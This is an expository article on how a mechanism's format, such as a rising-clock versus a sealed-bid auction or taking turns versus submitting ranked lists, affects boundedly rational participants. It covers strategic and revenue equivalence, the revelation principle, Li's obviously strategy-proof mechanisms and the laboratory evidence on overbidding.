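# How the format of a mechanism changes incentives for boundedly rational agents

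## When do two mechanisms count as equivalent?

Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with writing rules, such as those for auctions or school admissions, that lead people with private information and their own interests to a desired result. In standard theory, many sets of rules are interchangeable because participants who reason perfectly would reach the same result under each. Actual participants often behave quite differently under them. Economists call these participants boundedly rational agents because there are limits to how far they can or will work through cases, plan ahead, predict others or compute.

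The usual example compares two auctions. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 10 dollars. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, she and her rivals each write down one number, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one remaining wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. If her two rivals will go up to 7 and 9 dollars, she wins and pays 9 dollars in both auctions, by writing 10 in the first and being prepared to stay in until 10 in the second.

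### Rules, plans and a dominant strategy

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome, here a winner and a payment. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm write it as $M = (S_1, \dots, S_n, g)$, where $S_i$ is the set of strategies open to participant $i$ and $g$ assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. A strategy specifies an action for every situation in which the participant may have to act. In the sealed-bid auction it is one number, and in the clock auction it is an answer to "stay or leave?" at every price.

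Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, instead defines a mechanism by its whole game tree, which includes the order of moves and what each participant knows at each move. Under this definition, the paper auction and the clock are always different mechanisms, whereas under the shorter definition they can be the same one. The word "format" is useful for what the shorter definition omits: who acts when, which questions they face, what they see and how the rules are explained to them.

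The choice rule maps participants' private information to the outcome the designer wants. Both auctions are designed to implement the rule that the bidder with the highest value gets the painting and pays the second-highest value. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if every participant has a dominant strategy.

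In the second-price auction that strategy is to bid one's value. Vickrey gave the argument for this in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), where he sought a sealed-bid procedure "logically isomorphic" to the ordinary rising auction. Let $p$ be the highest bid among the rivals. The bidder gets $10 - p$ if her bid is above $p$ and nothing otherwise. Her bid therefore determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. She wants to win whenever $p$ is below 10 and to lose whenever it is above, and a bid of 10 achieves both.

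If she lowers her bid to 8, the outcome changes only if $p$ is between 8 and 10. If $p$ is 9, for example, she loses a painting she could have bought at a profit of 1 dollar. If she raises her bid to 12, the outcome changes only if $p$ is between 10 and 12, when she wins and pays more than the painting is worth to her. Vickrey assumed only that bidders do not collude. He also noted that bidders who need not guess their rivals' plans enjoy "a considerable saving in mental strain".

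### Same game, same outcome, same revenue

Economists call two mechanisms equivalent in at least three senses. The strictest is strategic equivalence, which holds when two games have the same reduced normal form. The normal form of a two-player game is a table with a row for each strategy of one player, a column for each strategy of the other, and the result in each cell. Merging identical rows and identical columns gives the reduced normal form.

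Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a small example in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*. Player 1 stops or continues. If he continues, player 2 stops or continues, and if she also continues, player 1 chooses again. Player 1 has four strategies, because a strategy specifies his second choice even if his first choice rules it out. The two strategies that begin with stopping always lead to the same ending, so the reduced normal form merges them and has three rows.

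| Player 1's plan | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Ending 1 | Ending 1 |
| Continue, then stop | Ending 2 | Ending 3 |
| Continue, then continue | Ending 2 | Ending 4 |

Merging duplicate strategies also shows when a clock auction is equivalent to a sealed-bid auction. Suppose the clock runs through the whole-dollar prices from 1 to 12 and bidders see only the price. A strategy specifies "stay" or "leave" at each price, so there are $2^{12} = 4096$ strategies. Only the first "leave" matters, so merging the duplicates reduces them to thirteen: leave at one of the twelve prices, or never leave. A bidder who must choose one of thirteen sealed bids faces the same table, provided the rule for ties is the same. Li adds the condition that bidders on the clock use only these cut-off strategies, because a clock that shows rivals leaving also allows plans like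 "leave once two others have left", which have no sealed-bid counterpart.

Vickrey described another format of the same game. A pointer falls from a prohibitively high price, and the first bidder to press a button wins. No signal announces this press, and the pointer keeps falling until a second bidder's press stops it and sets the price. Vickrey thought bidders would have some trouble learning when to press, which was an early remark that equivalent formats can differ in difficulty.

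How far can one redraw a game without changing its reduced normal form? Thompson answered this in 1952 in a RAND memorandum, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*. Two finite games share a reduced normal form exactly when four elementary changes to the game tree, repeated as often as necessary, lead from one to the other. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, list the four:

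- interchanging moves that players make in ignorance of each other
- coalescing successive moves of one player into a single move
- adding a superfluous move
- "inflation/deflation", which can alter what a player remembers of her own past

In *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games* (1994), Elmes and Reny objected to inflation/deflation because it does not preserve a game's strategic features. They proved that, for games in which players forget nothing, two of the other changes and a modified version of the third are enough without it. Coalescing is the most relevant change for auctions because it combines a long run of "stay or leave?" decisions into one choice of an exit price.

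The usual argument for treating all these games as equivalent is that a player can settle her whole plan before the game begins, so the order in which she carries it out does not matter. *The normal form is not sufficient* traces this argument through Myerson to von Neumann and Morgenstern. It assumes a lot about a person's ability to plan. Battigalli and colleagues remark that players need not see two games as the same even when they differ only by an interchange of moves, since only the player who moves first has reason to fear a spy.

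Some models of limited reasoning do not preserve the equivalence. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player reasons a limited number of steps and believes that others reason fewer. Battigalli (2024) points out in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method* that merging duplicate strategies can change the model's predictions. A player who reasons zero steps picks a strategy at random. He leaves at the first price half the time if he draws from the 4,096 clock strategies, but makes the lowest bid only one time in thirteen if he draws from the thirteen sealed bids. In games without a dominant strategy, the players who respond to him change their play too.

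Outcome equivalence is a weaker relation. It holds when two mechanisms carry out the same choice rule as long as everyone plays as predicted. Suppose three people stand in a line to receive three prizes, A, B and C. In one format, each person in turn takes a prize from those left. In the other, all three hand in rankings, and a clerk goes down the line and gives each person her highest-ranked prize among those left. Taking one's favourite remaining prize is dominant in the first format, and ranking honestly is dominant in the second. If everyone plays these strategies, each person gets the same prize in both formats.

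The two games still differ. The second person in line may face any of three pairs of remaining prizes and can plan to take either prize from each pair, so she has eight possible plans. A ranking of three prizes can express only six of them. The other two are circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Hardly anyone would want them, so the predicted results agree even though the tables differ. Li built his laboratory test on outcome equivalence. He compared three pairs of mechanisms, and the two mechanisms in each pair carry out the same choice rule.

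Revenue equivalence concerns only the seller's average income. Vickrey worked out the case of $N$ bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the winner pays her own bid, the equilibrium is for each bidder to offer $\frac{N-1}{N}$ of her value. The highest of the $N$ values averages $\frac{N}{N+1}$, so the average price is

$$\frac{N-1}{N} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{N-1}{N+1},$$

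which is also the average of the second-highest value, and hence the average price in a second-price auction. With two bidders and values between 0 and 20 dollars, the 10-dollar bidder offers 5 in a first-price auction and 10 in a second-price one, and the seller expects about 6.67 dollars from either. Any single sale may turn out differently, though, and the variance of the price is larger under the second-price rule by a factor of $\frac{2N}{N-1}$, or four with two bidders. The equality of averages also depends on bidders being alike. When Vickrey gave one of two bidders a fixed and known value, either auction could bring in more, depending on that value.

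It matters which of these relations an experiment relies on. A second-price sealed bid is strategically equivalent to a clock that hides rivals' exits. A first-price sealed bid is strategically equivalent to a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone takes the object and nobody learns anything before that. Matching procedures, and clocks that show rivals' exits, generally offer only outcome equivalence. Revenue equivalence bears on what a seller gains or loses by changing the format, but equal average revenue is poor evidence about behaviour, because some bidders' overbidding can offset others' underbidding.

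### The revelation principle

If formats are interchangeable, a designer may as well pick the most compact one. The revelation principle formalizes this idea for direct mechanisms, which ask each participant once for all her relevant private information. As Larson and Sandholm state it, if any mechanism carries out a choice rule in dominant strategies, then some direct mechanism does too, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in it. A parallel result holds for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is the best on average given the others' strategies.

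The proof is a construction. Write $\theta_i$ for participant $i$'s private information and $s_i^*(\theta_i)$ for the strategy she would play in the original mechanism. The designer appoints an intermediary who asks each participant for $\theta_i$ and then plays $s_i^*(\theta_i)$ on her behalf. A participant who lies and reports $\theta_i'$ gets $s_i^*(\theta_i')$ in place of $s_i^*(\theta_i)$. She could have played $s_i^*(\theta_i')$ herself in the original mechanism, and since $s_i^*(\theta_i)$ was dominant there,

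$$u_i\big(g(s_i^*(\theta_i), s_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(g(s_i^*(\theta_i'), s_{-i})\big)$$

for every combination $s_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Lying cannot help her.

If an intermediary takes each bidder's place in a rising-clock auction and leaves at the value the bidder reports, the result is the sealed-bid second-price auction. This is the direct mechanism corresponding to the clock auction, and by the revelation principle a designer loses nothing by using it.

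That conclusion assumes that the strategy each participant "would play", which the intermediary plays for her, is her best one, found without effort or error. The inequality compares only outcomes. It leaves out the effort of thinking, and it can hold without the participant knowing that it does. A bidder may therefore still write 12 on her slip of paper when honesty is provably her best strategy.

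The revelation principle can fail even for participants who make no mistakes, if thinking or communicating can lower their payoffs. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, construct a game in which two players each hold a string of $n$ bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most $k$ places, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. The players earn 1 if they correctly guess which is the case and have sent fewer than $k+2$ bits. A mediator who collects the first $k+1$ bits from each player can always tell them the answer, since strings that agree in at most $k$ places must differ somewhere in those bits. Sending these bits and following the mediator's advice is therefore an equilibrium. Truthfully reporting the whole string always exceeds the limit, so no choice of mediator makes it an equilibrium.

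Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004) that a mechanism with several steps can cut communication and computation from exponential to linear. Larson and Sandholm show that the principle can be made to hold for participants who must work out their own preferences, but only if everyone hands over her algorithms, her computing costs and the problem itself, and the mechanism does all the computing. They regard this as impractical.

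### What "different incentives" can mean

When someone writes that a clock and a sealed bid "have different incentive properties", there are two quite separate things this could mean.

In one kind of failure, the two formats have the same payoffs and the same best strategy, but the participant recognizes that strategy in only one of them. The bidder who offers 12 dollars for a painting she values at 10 is worse off by her own standards, and she would change her bid if she followed Vickrey's case-by-case argument. Li's notion of obvious strategy-proofness is an attempt to identify the formats in which she wouldn't need that reasoning.

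The other meaning is that thinking takes effort, and that the best strategy changes once this effort is counted against the payoff. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a guessing game. A player sees a large odd number and can declare it prime or composite, winning 2 dollars if she is right and losing 1,000 dollars if she is wrong, or she can pass and collect 1 dollar. Under standard theory, she should work out the answer however long the number is. But if the number is long enough, the effort of computing outweighs the extra dollar, and passing is the better choice.

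Costs of this kind can make a bidder act differently on the clock than in a sealed bid. Suppose a painting is worth either 4 or 16 dollars to the bidder, with equal chances, and an expert will tell her which for 1 dollar. Her one rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars, and he bids it honestly. In a sealed bid without the expert, she should bid the average of 10 dollars, for an expected gain of 2.50. The expert would raise that gain to 3.40 before the fee, but the improvement of 90 cents is less than the fee. On the clock, she can wait until the price reaches 4 dollars before hiring the expert, because she wants the painting at any lower price. One time in five, the rival has left by then and she never needs the advice. Her expected fee falls to 80 cents while the improvement is still 90, so she should plan to hire the expert if the price reaches 4 dollars.

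According to Larson and Sandholm, Compte and Jehiel proved that in some situations a bidder will pay for information in an ascending auction but not in a second-price auction. The two formats are then no longer strategically equivalent, even if the auction clock does not show when other bidders drop out. When a bidder's strategy includes deciding whether to pay for information, the bidder can learn from the rising price in time to affect that decision.

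The distinction is harder to draw in the laboratory. Experimenters usually tell bidders their values, so bidders don't have to find out what the object is worth. But working out how to bid still takes effort, and a bidder might reasonably decide that a few cents are not worth it. Halpern and Pass acknowledge the objection that any strategy can be "explained" by assuming that the alternatives take enough effort. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are poor because switching is a burden. An explanation based on effort therefore needs evidence beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain. One possible test is to raise the stakes, which should narrow the gap between formats if effort is the obstacle, but make little difference if the bidder cannot see the argument however long she looks.

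## How differently do people play equivalent formats?

In *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) ran laboratory experiments with both the sealed-bid second-price auction and the ascending clock. They told each bidder exactly what the object was worth to her. The values were affiliated, meaning that a high value for one bidder made high values for her rivals more likely. A bidder's own value therefore gave her some idea of what the others might bid, but affiliation does not change her dominant strategy, because Vickrey's argument holds whatever the highest rival bid is.

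According to *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* in EconPort's online handbook on experimental economics, the experimenter in the sealed-bid sessions posted the bids on a blackboard in descending order and calculated the winner's profit. In the clock sessions, the price rose in small steps at fixed intervals, bidders who left could not return, and everyone knew how many remained.

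After a brief period of learning, prices in the clock auctions settled at the theoretically predicted level, while prices in the sealed-bid auctions stayed above it. The evidence was limited, though, because by Li's count the comparison rested on two groups of bidders in each format, and repeated auctions among the same people are not independent observations.

### Overbidding in sealed bids

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked more closely at the sealed bids. Business and economics students in Houston bid in markets of five or ten. Each student's value was drawn uniformly from 0 to 28.30 dollars. Each started with 10 dollars to cover losses, and after every auction they all saw each bid next to the bidder's value. Kagel and Levin counted a bid as truthful if it was within five cents of the bidder's value.

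In second-price auctions with five bidders, 27 percent of bids were truthful, 67 percent were above the bidder's value and 6 percent were below it. With ten bidders, about a third were truthful and 58 percent were too high. The overbids looked like a fixed markup of roughly a dollar, whatever the bidder's value, although the estimate varied considerably with the data used. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the overbids, because bidding one's value is the best strategy for cautious and bold bidders alike.

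These students did adjust their bids in the right direction when the pricing rule changed. Kagel and Levin also ran first-price auctions, where theory predicts bids below value, and about 90 percent of bids were below value. They invented a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid and the equilibrium is to bid above one's value, and more than 80 percent of bids were above value. Yet most bidders missed the exact best bid in the second-price auction, the only one of the three where finding it doesn't require guessing about anyone else.

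Practice did little to make second-price bidders more truthful. Only 2 of 21 finished a series with five or more exactly truthful bids in a row, and Kagel and Levin found no sign that losing money taught people to bid truthfully afterward. Losses were also fairly rare. In markets of five, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so a given bidder lost money in about one auction in twenty.

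*Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a later reanalysis of the same data, found that efficiency rose over time even though bidders got no closer to the dominant strategy. They overbid just as often, but by more similar amounts. When everyone adds about the same markup, the bidder with the highest value still tends to win.

Experience with a different format seems to help bidders more than experience with the same one. Harstad (2000), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, again found substantial overbidding in second-price auctions, even among people who had bid in them before. People who had first taken part in an ascending auction bid closer to their values, so at least some of what they learned there carried over to the sealed format.

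The overbidding persists in newer experiments. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (Ke, Kubitz and Liu, 2026), bidders paid to enter a second-price auction and learned their full values only after paying. Those who entered bid above their values on average.

### Li's experiment: the auctions

Li wanted a larger comparison that went beyond a single pair of auctions. In August 2015 he recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and put them in 36 groups of four that stayed together for the whole session, treating each group as one observation. Half the groups played ten rounds of the ascending clock and then ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant of it. The other half played the sealed-bid counterparts. Li then randomly assigned each group to play ten rounds of one of two versions of a prize-allocation game. In each pair of mechanisms, one is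 obviously strategy-proof and the other is only strategy-proof.

In the auctions, the computer drew one amount between 10 and 110 dollars for the whole group and a separate amount between 0 and 20 dollars for each bidder. A bidder's value was the sum of the two, and she knew only that sum. Li used affiliated values partly to replicate the 1987 design and partly because, with independent values, a bidder with a very low value will almost surely lose and has little reason to care what she bids.

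In the sealed-bid auction, bidders had 90 seconds to enter a bid and could revise it as often as they liked. In the clock auction, the price started below everyone's value and rose in 25-cent steps until one bidder remained. The screen showed how many bidders were still in, so the two formats were outcome equivalent but not strategically equivalent. Zhang (2026) recounts in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch later tested the display separately from the clock's other features.

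People may be more used to rising prices than to second-price sealed bids, so a difference in play could reflect familiarity rather than the format. Li therefore added a variant, the "plus-X" auction, that participants had probably never seen. The computer drew an extra amount X between 0 and 3 dollars and revealed it only afterwards. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest bid plus X, and she then paid that sum. In the clock version, the price rose by another X dollars after the second-to-last bidder left, and the last bidder won only if she stayed in until it stopped. The screen showed "1 or 2" active bidders near the end so that she could not tell when she was alone.

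Truthful bidding is still dominant, because Vickrey's argument holds with the highest rival bid plus X in place of the highest rival bid. Suppose a bidder values the prize at 60 dollars and her highest rival bids 57. If X is 2 dollars, a bid of 60 wins and she pays 59. If the rival instead bids 58.50 and X is 2.50, the price is 61 and a bid of 60 loses. A bid of 62 would win, but she would pay a dollar more than the prize is worth to her.

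Li did not mention dominant strategies in the instructions or advise subjects how to play. He kept the instructions for the two formats in each pair similar in length and reading level. After each round, subjects saw the result, their own profit, the winner's profit and the bids from highest to lowest.

He measured errors as the difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The second-highest bid sets the price in the standard auctions, so this is the difference between the actual price and the price if everyone had played the dominant strategy of bidding truthfully.

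| Average error in the second-highest bid, in dollars | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1 to 5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6 to 10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Plus-X auction, rounds 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Plus-X auction, rounds 6 to 10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

All four gaps are statistically significant and large in money terms. With truthful play, the winner of a standard auction would expect a profit of about 4 dollars, and even in the later rounds the typical error in the sealed-bid price was larger than that. A clock auction was 31 percentage points more likely than a sealed one to end within 2 dollars of the predicted price. In the plus-X auctions the difference was 28 points, so familiarity cannot be the main reason for the gap.

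Sealed bidders in the standard auction improved with practice, and this was the only one of the four formats with significant learning. In the first five rounds, they made large errors in both directions. The second-highest bid was on average 1.59 dollars below the second-highest value, but the differences varied so much that this average is indistinguishable from zero. In the last five rounds, the second-highest bid was on average 4.22 dollars above the second-highest value. The average error in those rounds was 4.99 dollars, so almost all the remaining error was overbidding. The students thus developed the habit that Kagel and Levin had found only after some practice. In the clock auction, the average deviation stayed under a dollar throughout.

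### Li's experiment: four prizes and a queue

The third pair of mechanisms involves no bidding. Both carry out a random serial dictatorship, which is the earlier example of people in a line for prizes, but with a random order. Li used four money prizes with different values between $0 and $1.25. Each subject saw all four values and her own priority score from 1 to 10, with higher scores going earlier.

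In one version, groups of four subjects took turns picking from the prizes still on the screen. In the other, all four submitted ranked lists and the computer picked for them. The dominant strategy with lists is simply to rank the prizes by their money value. But 36 percent of the games with lists ended in a different allocation from the one truthful play would have produced, compared with 7 percent of the games with turns. With lists, the rate fell from 43 percent in the first five rounds to 29 percent in the last five, but the gap between the formats remained wide.

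Subjects submitted an incorrect list 29 percent of the time. The most common error, which made up 18 percent of the incorrect lists, was to put the second-best prize first and the best prize second. This swap can never help, because the subject gets the smaller prize if both are available, and if someone has already taken one, she gets the other whichever way she ranked them.

A ranked list offers more opportunities for a visible mistake than a single pick does, so the comparison could make the turn-taking version look better than it is. Li therefore worked out which prize each submitted list would have picked at that person's turn and counted only the mistakes that affected a choice. By this count, 17.8 percent of choices with lists were wrong in the first five rounds and 10.7 percent in the last five. When subjects took turns, 2.6 percent were wrong in both halves.

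In this pair of games, unlike in the auctions, subjects knew what the prizes were worth to everyone else. The four prizes also always added up to the same total, so no subject's choice could make the group richer or poorer. Auction bidders may bid too much out of spite or too little out of generosity, but Li argues that such motives could not easily produce the same gap in both kinds of game.

In February 2017, at a referee's suggestion, Li had each group play the game only once, for more money. He recruited 404 new subjects in 101 groups. Prizes ranged from 0 to 15 dollars, twelve times the earlier stakes, and each session lasted about ten minutes. The game missed the dominant-strategy outcome 40 percent of the time when subjects submitted lists and 8 percent of the time when they took turns. A third of the subjects who submitted lists got them wrong, which cost them 2.30 dollars on average,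 and swapping the top two prizes was again the most common mistake. Subjects who had taken a course in game theory did no better, with 34 percent submitting an incorrect list, compared with 33 percent of the others.

The higher stakes did not narrow the gap. In the first round of the earlier low-stakes games, the failure rates were 44 percent with lists and 17 percent with turns, and neither differs significantly from its high-stakes counterpart. The comparison is imperfect because the low-stakes subjects had already taken part in twenty auctions. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people were merely saving effort.

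Zhang, who collected further experiments on mechanisms with a dominant strategy, judges the evidence for simpler formats favorable on balance, with large gains in some settings and marginal ones in others. But Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) found no improvement from a new obviously strategy-proof mechanism for uniform rationing, one of several alternatives to the direct mechanism that they tested. Uniform rationing divides a fixed amount among people who each want a certain share, and caps the shares at a common level if the requests add up to too much.

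### Small games as tables and trees

Auctions and prize lists are complicated, but the format might also matter in games with only a few outcomes. Suppose player 1 can stop, in which case he gets 2 dollars and player 2 gets 5, or continue. If he continues, player 2 either accepts, and each gets 3 dollars, or refuses, and both get nothing. An experimenter can present this game as a tree, where player 2 decides only after player 1 has continued, or as a table, where both choose at the same time and player 2's choice counts only if player 1 continues. Refusing always costs player 2 three dollars in the tree, but in the table it costs her nothing if player 1 stops, and he will want to stop if he thinks she will refuse.

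Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, had subjects play two-person games presented as trees and as tables. The games all had the same equilibrium outcomes, but the presentation significantly affected the strategies subjects chose. Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, tested representative examples of the simplest such games, in which each player has two choices, and also found that choices differed systematically between the tree and the table.

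The order of moves can affect play even when later movers can't see what earlier movers did. The economist David Kreps had asked whether two trees with the same table could produce reliably different play. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, found that they could, based on three experiments on contributing to a public good, drawing from a shared resource and coordinating with others. Because the trees in each comparison share a table, later movers cannot have seen the earlier moves, which would have given them more strategies and made the tables differ.

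The results are less consistent when experimenters compare a plan with live play. Many experiments use the strategy method, which asks a participant in advance what she would do in every situation and then carries out the part of the plan that applies. In live play, she responds after learning what the other player has done. In a 2011 survey of experiments that tried both methods, Brandts and Charness often found no difference between them. This is in some tension with Li's results on ranked lists, since a list is also a plan made in advance.

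The two literatures should be compared with caution, partly because most of these small games have no correct answer to measure against. When Li's subjects bid differently on the clock, we can tell from the dominant strategy which group was making mistakes. But a player who refuses a low offer in live play that she would have accepted in a written plan may want something other than money. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* (Chen and Schonger, 2023) argues that plans and live play are strategically equivalent in money payoffs, but that the game people actually play depends on their utilities, for which the equivalence can fail. For instance, somebody might enjoy having written down that she would refuse an insulting offer, even if the offer never comes. Such a gap could appear between two perfectly rational players, whereas a bidder who knows her value and bids above it in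 a second-price auction gains no money by it.

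## Why is a dominant strategy easier to see in some formats?

In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values a painting at 10 dollars may bid 11, a mistake that bidders seldom make in a rising-clock auction. Li attributes the difference to the comparison each format requires. To see that 11 is the worse bid, the sealed bidder has to go through the possible rival bids one at a time and compare what 10 and 11 would bring her against each. Economists call this contingent reasoning. In the clock auction she can skip it because a much cruder comparison gives her the right answer.

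### Comparing the worst with the best

Li makes the idea precise for any game tree by defining where two strategies of the same player first diverge. An information set is a point at which the player must move, described by what she knows then. It is an earliest point of departure for two strategies if they prescribe different actions there and she could reach it while following either one. In a clock auction, if one strategy is to leave at 10 dollars and another is to leave at 6, they diverge at the price of 6. The price of 7 does not count, because a bidder who leaves at 6 never sees it. In a sealed-bid auction, all strategies diverge when the bidder submits her bid.

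Let $s_i$ be the strategy under test and $s_i'$ an alternative. Strategy $s_i$ is obviously dominant if, for every alternative and at every earliest point of departure $I$,

$$\sup_{h \in I,\; s_{-i},\; d} u_i(h, s_i', s_{-i}, d) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in I,\; s_{-i},\; d} u_i(h, s_i, s_{-i}, d).$$

Here $h$ is her exact position in the game, which she may not know, $s_{-i}$ stands for the others' strategies, and $d$ stands for chance events. The left side is the best payoff she could get if she departs from $s_i$, and the right side is the worst she could get if she keeps to it. Checking ordinary dominance instead means comparing the payoffs from departing and keeping to $s_i$ separately for each combination of the others' strategies. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, or OSP, if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy whatever her private information. Every OSP mechanism is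 strategy-proof, but many strategy-proof mechanisms are not OSP.

The sealed-bid second-price auction is one of these. The bidder who values the item at $10 would gain the following amounts from bidding $10 or $11 against three possible rival bids.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 10 | Gain from bidding 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 10.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 15.00 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, a bid of 10 does at least as well as a bid of 11. But the inequality fails, because the largest gain in the right-hand column is 7 dollars and the smallest in the middle column is 0. If the bidder knows only that she might win cheaply with a bid of 11 and might gain nothing with a bid of 10, she has no reason to choose 10.

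Suppose the price in the clock auction has reached 6 dollars. If she leaves, she gets 0. If she stays and plans to leave at her value of 10, she gets 0 if a rival outlasts her and up to 4 dollars if none does. The worst result of staying is therefore as good as the best result of leaving. At a price of 11, leaving is at least as good as staying, because leaving brings 0 and staying brings either 0 or a loss, since she can now win only by overpaying. She doesn't have to think about what her rivals will do at either price.

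Only one of Li's two prize games passes the same test. When players submit ranked lists, a player who ranks four prizes honestly might get her third favourite, but if she listed her second favourite first, she might get that one. Honest ranking is therefore not obviously dominant, even though swapping the two can never help her. When players take turns, she sees which prizes are left and gets whichever she picks, so picking her favourite is obviously dominant.

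An OSP mechanism also prevents any group of participants from changing their play together in a way that makes all of them strictly better off. Suppose some group could do this, and consider the first member to depart from her obviously dominant strategy. She ends up better off, so at the point where she departs, one possible result of departing is better than one possible result of not departing, which obvious dominance rules out.

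### What a participant can recognise without working through cases

The definition is of interest beyond the clock auction because Li connects it to a model of a person who cannot reason contingently. Li introduces the model with a game that has four outcomes. Player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 chooses l or r. Player 1 ranks the outcomes A, B, C, D from best to worst.

| | Game 1: player 2 plays l | Game 1: player 2 plays r | Game 2: player 2 plays l | Game 2: player 2 plays r |
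|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays L | A | C | A | C |
| Player 1 plays R | B | D | D | B |

In game 1, L is dominant. If player 2 plays l, L gives player 1 A instead of B, and if she plays r, it gives him C instead of D. Game 2 is the same except that the two outcomes of R are swapped. L is not dominant in game 2, because R is better when player 2 plays r.

Suppose player 1 knows which outcomes can follow each of his moves, but not which outcome of one move corresponds to which outcome of the other. He knows that L may lead to A or C and that R may lead to B or D. This is true of both games, so he cannot tell which one he is playing or be sure that L is the better move, even when it is.

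In Li's generalisation, two mechanisms are indistinguishable to a participant if she can pair her decision points and actions in one with those in the other so that the same sequences of experience are possible and the same outcomes may follow each sequence. He proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that the participant cannot distinguish from the real one.

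If the inequality fails at some point, one can construct an indistinguishable mechanism in which following the strategy leads to its worst possible outcome and departing leads to its best, so the strategy is not dominant in that mechanism. If the inequality holds at every point, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of following the strategy. Indistinguishable mechanisms share the same sets of possible outcomes, so the strategy is dominant in all of them.

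Second-price and third-price sealed-bid auctions are indistinguishable in this sense. In both, a bidder either wins and pays no more than her bid or pays nothing. In a third-price auction it is sensible to bid above one's value, as students did in Kagel and Levin's experiment, so a bidder who is unsure of the pricing rule could reasonably bid 12 for a painting worth 10 to her. If the auction is second-price, she has made a mistake about the rules. Li's account therefore differs from most models of limited reasoning, in which players know the rules but misjudge each other. Those models predict no mistakes in a strategy-proof mechanism, except by players who do not reason at all, because a dominant strategy is a best reply to any belief about the others.

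The theorem can also be read to mean that a designer can convince a participant that a strategy is dominant with only part of the rules. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) gives the example of the 2017 auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission traded 19.8 billion dollars of radio spectrum. Part of it was a reverse auction that paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. The Commission made each station an offer, and the station could quit and keep its rights or continue. If it continued, it either sold at that price or received a lower offer. The algorithms that set the offers had to solve very hard interference problems, and most stations could not have checked them. But a station could see, without checking them, that it should continue while the offer exceeded the value of its rights and quit as soon as it did not.

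### Which mechanisms qualify

The clock and the reverse auction belong to one family of mechanisms, and Li proves that for a large class of problems no mechanism outside it is OSP. In these problems, each participant is either in or out of the allocation, and a single number describes what being in is worth to her. Examples include auctions of one object, procurement contracts and decisions on whether to build a public project.

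In what Li calls a personal-clock auction, a buyer faces a going price from her first real choice onward and can quit for a fixed amount, usually nothing. The price can only get worse for her, and whenever it does, she has an opportunity to quit. If she stays, she either wins at the going price or ends up without the object and receives the fixed amount. The same rules apply to sellers, except that they face an offer that can only fall. Li proves that every personal-clock auction implements some allocation rule in obviously dominant strategies. Conversely, any mechanism that implements an allocation rule in obviously dominant strategies is a personal-clock auction, once one deletes the branches that nobody playing those strategies would reach.

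Without these conditions, the right choice is no longer obvious. Suppose the price could jump from 8 dollars to 12 with no chance to leave in between. The bidder who values the item at 10 dollars and stays at 8 might then have to pay 12, which is worse than leaving, so staying is no longer obviously right. If the price could fall, she might stay at 11 dollars in the hope of winning later at 6, so leaving is no longer obviously right.

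The theory also allows different bidders to face different prices, the steps to depend on what others have done, and bidders to learn anything or nothing about the history of the auction. It therefore does not determine whether a clock should show when rivals leave. Stricter requirements leave fewer options. Li reports that if the object must go to a bidder with the highest value and only the winner pays, the ascending auction is the only OSP format.

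These results also limit the revelation principle. The ascending clock auction is obviously strategy-proof, but the corresponding direct mechanism, the second-price sealed-bid auction, is not. A designer who wants an obviously dominant strategy therefore cannot always replace a sequential mechanism with one that asks bidders to report their full valuations at once.

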